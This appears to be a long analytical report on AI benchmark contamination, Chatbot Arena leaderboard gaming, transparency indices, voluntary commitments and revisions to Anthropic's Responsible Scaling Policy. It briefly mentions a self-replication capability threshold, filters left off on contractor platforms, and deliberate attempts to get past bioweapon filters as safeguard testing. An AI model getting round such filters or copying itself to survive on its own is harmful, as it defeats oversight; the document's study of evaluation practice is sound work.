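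The researchers found at least one duplicate for 77.5% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every question in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises. They found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, although Olmo 3's developers had used that benchmark to evaluate the model. They found no copies of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a model has to solve.

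The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how thorough the search is. With only the closest match for each question, it drops to 28.4%, and searching all the pretraining data would probably push it above 77.5%. The definition was also broad, counting texts that matched only part of a problem.

To see whether such copies raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where they tried several ways of rewording the questions.

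| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: held-out half | Reworded copies: trained half | Reworded copies: held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on the ones it had practised. It had apparently learned to solve this type of puzzle, yet its score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed about the same. Practising on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped and sometimes did harm. Reworded MBPP exercises improved results on both the practised and unseen questions. They also raised the score on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of that learning seems to have been more general.

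Fine-tuning only on copies is unrealistic, so the researchers also tried a mixture of 10,000 examples in which 5% were reworded MuSR questions. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the questions with reworded copies in the mixture and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% after fine-tuning on clean data. The corresponding figures for another model, Qwen3, were 65.6%, 52.0% and 53.6%. So a modest number of reworded copies clearly raises scores on the same questions, but the evidence that it helps with other questions is mixed. The 5% share may also be too high for many benchmarks, because it came from the rate of duplicates for MBPP, whose simple exercises are common on the internet.

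Practice on questions similar to a benchmark's is reasonable if the buyer's work also resembles the benchmark. Students practise on old exam papers, and a company buying a coding model may only want it to handle common tasks well. But people also use benchmark scores to judge how a model will cope with unfamiliar problems, and such practice makes the scores too high for that purpose. Spiesberger and colleagues think recent gains are partly real and partly due to such practice, but they do not estimate the proportions.

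### Chatbot Arena and the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed set of questions to leak. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMSYS (2024) described it as an open-source project by members of the research group LMSYS and the University of California, Berkeley. It soon became the leaderboard that developers most wanted to top.

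Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If model i has strength βᵢ and model j has strength βⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Arena rescales the strengths into points like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

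*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could raise their Arena scores without improving a model. Arena let them test several unreleased variants at once, see the scores privately and publish only the variant they preferred. The researchers sampled 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, tested just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so these counts are approximate. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

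Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score, μ, plus random error with standard deviation σ, because a different set of visitors votes on each variant. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all N do is F(x)^N. The best score therefore exceeds the true one, on average, by

E[max] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

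The expected gain is positive whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is about 0.6σ for two variants, 1.5σ for 10 and 2.0σ for 27. The first few variants bring most of the gain, so a limit of 10 would still leave three-quarters of the gain from 27.

The gain from testing several variants and keeping the best score depends on σ, the standard error of a score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 11, and a developer could expect to gain about 17 points by keeping the best of 10 equally good variants, or 22 with 27 variants. The researchers' simulations produced larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with roughly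 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 for 20 in another.

Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, since their margins overlap. That is true, but a developer can benefit from ordinary noise alone by publishing only its best score. The formula fits both sides' figures because σ falls as votes accumulate, halving when the number of votes quadruples. Arena's estimate of the gain seems closer to the truth than 100 points, though in the experiment a 17-point difference moved a model past four others.

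Real variants also differ from one another. In the same study, two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. The gain from choosing the better variant is then partly genuine, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. But the variant that most pleases Arena's voters may not be the best at anything else. In April 2025 Arena disclosed that Meta's listed Llama 4 model was a version customized for human preference, and said Meta should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

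Singh and colleagues also found that some of Arena's prompts are repeats, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 coming back word for word in January 2025. Developers who run their own models see every prompt those models receive, so developers with more models on the site can collect more prompts to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to the live leaderboard.

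Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to visitors less often than other models.

### Arena's promises since 2024

Cohere's staff asked Arena about this in November 2024. The next month Arena published a policy that, according to Singh and colleagues, committed it to showing models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues then measured the rates from January to March 2025. On each developer's busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that its policy explained this. If so, the policy's exception for the best models allowed most of what Cohere had complained about.

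Arena revised its rules after the study. The table compares the policy it issued in May 2025, when it was named LMArena, with its current one, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| | May 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private variants | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Warning label on scores | Until 2,000 new votes, if the developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel | Until "enough" new votes, after any anonymous test before release |
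| How often each model appears | Published numerical weights | "Typically uniform", with adjustments |
| Data for outsiders | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July 2025 | "A fraction" of the data collected |
| Retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |

The warning label now covers more cases, which is an improvement because even two variants give some advantage. New votes also reduce the advantage that comes from luck, though they do not remove one that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes. For example, if a model gained 11 points by selection over its first 3,000 votes and Arena then adds 2,000 new votes to the same total, the gain falls to roughly 7.

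Another rule deals fairly directly with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants its score listed at an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release to the public, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it differs. Arena also logs changes to its scoring in a public *Leaderboard Changelog*, which had new entries in October 2026.

Arena's rules on sampling and data have become vaguer. In May 2025 the published rules gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, a top-ten model a weight of 3, and most others a weight of 1. In April 2026 Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* replaced these numbers with a general reference to adjustments, giving more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example. The current policy omits the example. Arena says that its scoring corrects for unequal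 sampling, but developers whose models appear more often would still collect more prompts. The policy also no longer promises to share every leaderboard vote. It now refers to sharing "a fraction", which could mean a fraction of all Arena's data, including conversations. Arena may therefore still be sharing every vote, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the earlier wording.

Arena never adopted the study's two main recommendations, to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants per developer, for example at three. Arena is also now a business, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. A cap would probably annoy the developers who test the most variants, and some of them may be paying customers.

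### Held-out and regularly replaced tests

A held-out test keeps its questions away from model developers. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and gave AI models tasks that those businesses' engineers work on. The solutions have never been on the public internet, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. The best system solved 38.8% of the tasks.

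This protection is expensive, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each system eight times per task, which reduces the effect of luck but does not make the ten tasks more representative of programming in general. If a system solved each task either every time or never, the standard error on a score of 38.8% would be about 15 points, compared with about 2 points for the same score on Verified's 500 tasks. A small secret test can show that a public score is greatly inflated, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

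Secret test questions can also leak through use. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, as Arena does with its visitors' prompts. The developer then has the questions, though not the answers. Evaluators can use contracts to forbid developers from keeping the questions, or an outside body can run the test blind, but each further round of testing creates another chance for a leak.

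Other kinds of gaming do not require a leak. A developer who submits 27 variants to a secret test and publishes the best result can still expect to gain about 2σ. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting submissions or publishing all the scores. Practice on similar questions is harder to prevent. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the questions raised the score on the held-out half, which was effectively a secret test, by about 21 points. A held-out test therefore gives better protection if its questions also differ in kind from the public ones.

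Replacing the questions regularly deals with leaks and with tests that have become too easy. In October 2026 the AI coding company Cognition replaced version 1.1 of its benchmark with a harder one and ran the same models on both. The results in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) include these:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
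| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The new version separates the models much better. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder 1.0 grew from under 8 points to more than 21. But SWE-2 fell behind three models it had beaten before, and the reason isn't clear from the scores alone. It may have been unusually well suited to the old tasks. Version 2.0 may also measure somewhat different skills, because its tasks are larger, cover more kinds of work and are graded more strictly.

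A benchmark's replacement schedule has to match how quickly models improve. Top scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so an annual replacement would have come too late. Each new version also needs checking. In the Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, 1,430 reviews in all. AI may reduce this work. OpenAI reports that models now make it practical to inspect tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be too expensive. Its agents classed fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did, but found the same broad types of fault.

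*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and, where a cleaner subset of the tasks exists, a second score on that subset. With Verified, buyers could have seen a second score that left out the 82 flawed tasks. The norm would make neglect easier to spot, and buyers could enforce it by ignoring scores without a trail. Somebody would still have to pay for the audits and act on any errors found.

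## Voluntary disclosure: why reporting rose and then fell

Buyers have to rely mostly on what a developer publishes to find out whether its model was trained on a benchmark's questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Twelve had published results showing what their models could do, but only four had published risk evaluations when they released the model.

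### How the index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard that university researchers, most of them at Stanford, have compiled three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people build other products on. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, and each "yes" earns a point. The questions cover the data, labour and computing used to build the model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. Two researchers score each answer separately and settle any differences, and the company can then contest the result.

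A company earns a point for publishing information, whether or not its conduct was good. Alarming safety results would earn the same point as reassuring ones.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Developers that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Mean score | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

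### The 2024 rise

The researchers used the same 100 questions in 2023 and 2024 but collected the answers differently. In 2023 they searched the internet for what companies had already published. In 2024 they wrote to the companies' leaders, asked for a report answering every question, and discussed the draft scores with them over several weeks.

Most of the rise came from this process. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the mean. Without those points, the mean would have been about 44, only 7 points above the 2023 figure. Some of those 7 points may come from information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed.

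Companies gave several reasons for leaving questions unanswered. Some feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others didn't have the information, or would have had to get it from a supplier. In large companies, it was also hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a disclosure. A request from outside probably helps most with these approvals, because it gives an employee a reason and a deadline for collecting them. It does much less to ease concerns about lawsuits or trade secrets.

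The pattern of new disclosures fits this fairly well. The largest number concerned labour, partly because several companies confirmed that they had hired no outside workers to produce training data. The share of available points that companies earned for access to training data, where the legal risk is high, fell from 20% to 7%. But some companies disclosed things they might have preferred to keep quiet. AI21 Labs and Writer, which sell models to businesses, published their carbon emissions from training for the first time. AI21's total score rose by 50 points and OpenAI's by one.

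### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The mean fell by 17 points in 2025, and most of that fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, whereas the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
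|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

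The mean for these nine fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about 6 points rather than 17. That figure depends heavily on IBM, whose score rose. The other eight fell by about 11 points on average. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, and the median change was a 6-point drop.

Who wrote the reports also changed. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but in 2025 the index team had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's from public material. The mean for the other seven fell by only about 2 points. Leaving those two out probably understates the decline in disclosure, however. Anyone could download Mistral's main model in 2024, but its main model in 2025 was closed, so the company had become less open no matter who wrote its report. A company that stops answering questions is also disclosing less, which is what the index is supposed to measure.

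The change in questions is the hardest to correct for. Only nine of the 100 stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Some questions became easier, for instance by asking for only the five largest sources of data. The new set was probably harder overall, but measuring the difference in points would require scoring the same companies on both sets. Cognition made this kind of comparison when it replaced its coding benchmark.

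The best evidence of a real decline is therefore in individual answers. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and reported the computation, energy and carbon figures. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but later stopped naming one. It had also described how staff and automated systems caught people misusing GPT-4, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. In the equivalent passage for o3, OpenAI said only that the model could refuse some requests for images.

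Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate decline, and some are weaker than others. Meta lost a point because it no longer gave the number of chips it had used, but it did give the chip type and the total chip time of 7.38 million hours, which is arguably more useful. Disclosure still seems to have fallen at most of the returning companies, though the headline figure makes the decline look much larger than it was.

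The six companies included in all three editions averaged 35.8 in the first, 53.8 in the second and 43.0 in the third, keeping about two-fifths of their 2024 gain. Meta and OpenAI, which led this group in 2023, had its two lowest scores in the third edition.

### Disclosure that depends on someone asking

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other companies.

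That last reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other companies. The seven companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because secretive companies are less likely to write a report. To gauge how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a downloadable model or a log of changes. The report writers averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller, which suggests writing a report raises a company's score, although six indicators are a small sample.

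Discussion of the draft scores also still worked in 2025. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised the mean score by almost 10 points. So the method still produced information, but fewer companies were willing to take part in the first stage.

AI21's lapsed answers point to another weakness. A disclosure about one model doesn't cover its successor, so a company has to collect the figures and approve their release again for each new model. The researchers have to repeat their work too, and the 2025 edition took them a year. The index is close to a one-off fix that the researchers keep renewing, since neither they nor the companies are obliged to continue.

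Customers may be better at getting developers to disclose information, because they can buy elsewhere. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they had taken part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In 2025 the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored 68 on average, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

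Those high scorers may also lose less by disclosing. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and disclosed how it spent the money. Wan and colleagues observed that the companies whose models had probably used the most computation were the least open about it. Google explained that computation figures, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors. In the earlier inequality, L is the business a company loses to rivals by complying. L is large here, and a researcher's request does not reduce it.

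### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and her colleagues proposed the model card, a document meant to cover a model's intended uses, performance and limits. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, later built the card into its site as an ordinary part of each model's files.

Model cards have lasted on Hugging Face, but the platform has little influence over what developers put in them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform's 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them, but safety-specific fields for only 376. Sections on bias and risk are optional in the standard template, and many developers write little there beyond a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. More popular models did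 not have more thorough documentation, so demand from users evidently isn't enough to improve it.

OpenAI published a longer system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, several leading developers promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and safety evaluations. After that, a developer that didn't publish a report could be breaking its promise.

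Three cases from 2025 show how the practice weakened:

- Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Google had told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first public version experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced.
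- Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on how the company classified its own model. The White House text was ambiguous enough to allow this. For the companies that signed in July 2023, it covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if "current" meant July 2023, but OpenAI could reasonably say it wasn't if "current" meant the date of each release. Nobody was responsible for deciding between these readings, so the company's own reading prevailed.

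Thin reports are more common than missing ones. In the 2025 index, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, though many of them publish cards. Companies now tend to acknowledge such gaps. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave a more specific reason, such as that details of its training data could help people corrupt it.

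Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models still rarely published results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which cover qualities such as fairness and privacy. By then, California had made some safety reporting compulsory for the largest developers.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Public reporting was one of eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The other commitments included having people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments and did not have to report on their progress.

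*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, with a mean of 92%. Several received full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the mean for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with a mean of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The second-lowest mean was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

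A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. Wang and colleagues argue that because at least one company met each security indicator, others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. Companies had promised to "protect children", for example, without saying what that required, and the two initial scorers disagreed on about a quarter of all their decisions.

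The scores also describe only one point in time. Without a comparable measurement from before July 2023, they can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour or whether any improvement was later lost. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but the first group included most of the largest developers, which may have been doing more already. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done about each commitment six months after making it, which would have provided at least an early baseline.

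Asking companies again about weight security seems to have increased disclosure. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies described measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit some of those disclosures to the index. The two studies have only six companies in common, so comparing them gives an imperfect measure of improvement. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, which makes the studies less independent than they look.

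### The NeurIPS impact statement

Researchers have also tried voluntary and compulsory disclosure among themselves. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a section on its possible effects on society. The organizers wanted authors to consider harmful uses and failures as well as benefits. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out that they offered little official guidance on how to write the section.

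Enforcement was light. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the chairs sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

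The next year's chairs replaced the separate section with a compulsory checklist. It covered limitations, reproducibility and research ethics as well as harm to society, and answering "no" was not in itself grounds for rejection. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper. But the discussion counted towards the page limit, so authors short of space had a new reason to leave it out, even though the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

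Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of social impact in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%. Of the 231 discussions they read closely, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and about 2% described one that the authors had put into practice. Authors who chose to write about impact seldom proposed ways to reduce harm, so compulsory statements from everyone else would probably have added few such proposals.

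Meanwhile, ethics review grew. Liu and colleagues counted 50 papers with public ethics reviews in 2021 and another 215 rejected papers whose reviews were private, compared with 13 papers that went to advisers in 2020. They also report that NeurIPS could now reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

The change looks more like a justified revision than erosion when judged by the original purpose. The checklist still made every author consider possible harms, and people other than the authors scrutinized many more papers. The chairs had consulted widely and had no obvious commercial interest in the outcome, unlike a company that decides its latest model doesn't need a system card. But about two-thirds of papers no longer contained any visible discussion of their effects on society, which was a loss for readers. The chairs could have limited that loss by keeping the statement outside the page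 limit, or by requiring one whenever a reviewer flagged a paper.

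## Safety commitments that a company can rewrite

A company that loosens its frontier safety framework may get a model to market sooner, so its revisions need closer reading than those of the NeurIPS chairs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record. It was the first framework of its kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

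### The if-then design

When Anthropic wrote the policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and the risks it worried about lay in the future. It therefore promised stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a capability threshold. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood more capable models better.

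The pause commitment gave these conditions force because a model could not go ahead until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with the best-known wording, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to include the pledge, opens with the same sentence.

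A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic might then lower its safeguards, and if it did, it would also press the US government to regulate.

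Suppose a rival is about to release a model that could help make a biological weapon, with weaker filters than Anthropic's. The 2023 wording would have required Anthropic to keep its own safeguards unless a catastrophe was close, while the 2024 wording could have let it relax them in an ordinary commercial race. The pledge on the opening page stayed the same, so a reader who skipped the footnotes would have missed the change.

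### How the main clauses changed

| Clause | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to assess models | Every 3 months | Every 6 months, or sooner if effective compute quadruples | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Evidence required | Tests chosen in advance | An argument that the model is well short of each threshold | An assessment of overall risk |
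| A model that can copy itself and survive on its own | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers more testing | No separate threshold |
| Tests for the next safety level | Ready before models reach the current level | Promise dropped in March 2025 | No such promise |
| Delay if safeguards are not ready | Yes, except in an extreme emergency | Yes, unless a rival is less careful | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |

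Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

Several of the 2024 changes to the policy followed Anthropic's own lapses. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had added little risk. The new version doubled the interval between assessments and dropped the fixed margin, which Anthropic said nobody could yet calculate with confidence.

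These revisions may well be justified, since a rushed test can miss more than a late one. But Anthropic alone judged whether its lapses mattered, and it resolved two of them by relaxing the rule.

The timing of a change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that people seeking help with a biological weapon were more likely to trick a model than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

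### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge and divided the policy into two parts, the first describing what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and the second what every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of the recommendations in the second part that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

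The split most clearly weakened Anthropic's security promises. Under the old policy, more capable models would have required roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND meant to stop governments from stealing a model. That standard is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model above its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In the second, every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. One careless rival close behind rules out both situations, so the promise lapses when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its current text says it would "strongly consider"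 doing so.

Anthropic mainly kept the protections already in place. It still promises to maintain ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also kept a senior official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It added a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it need not delay a model to do so.

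The largest addition is the Risk Report, which, unlike a system card, covers all the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models would pose much of the same risk anyway. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

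The report of August 2026 showed that a safeguard can remain in a company's written commitments without operating in practice. Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its bioweapon filters had not run on its platforms for human feedback, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

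That gap lasted through most of version 2.2 and into version 3.1, so the rewrite did not cause it. The new reporting duty may have helped reveal it, because Anthropic must now describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has listed. But the duty also gives the company some leeway, because it can either keep its practices in line with a Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations".

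Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades in public but does not treat as firm commitments. By April 2026 it had met two, launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to find ways around its own bioweapon filters at least as well as the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is a good start, though Anthropic both chose the goals and judged whether it had met them.

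### Anthropic's case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every leading developer, so one company's pause may achieve little if the others carry on. Anthropic thinks a pause could even make things worse, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In terms of the earlier inequality, Anthropic is claiming that L, the business lost to rivals, now harms safety as well as the company's finances.

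Thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. Yet passing those tests did not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak basis for persuading governments and other companies to act.

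Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0, also argued that the old design gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public might then get a misleading picture of the risk. Removing the penalty for frank assessments should make them more likely.

Karnofsky stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and argued that some higher standards were out of reach. RAND had described its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable governments, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

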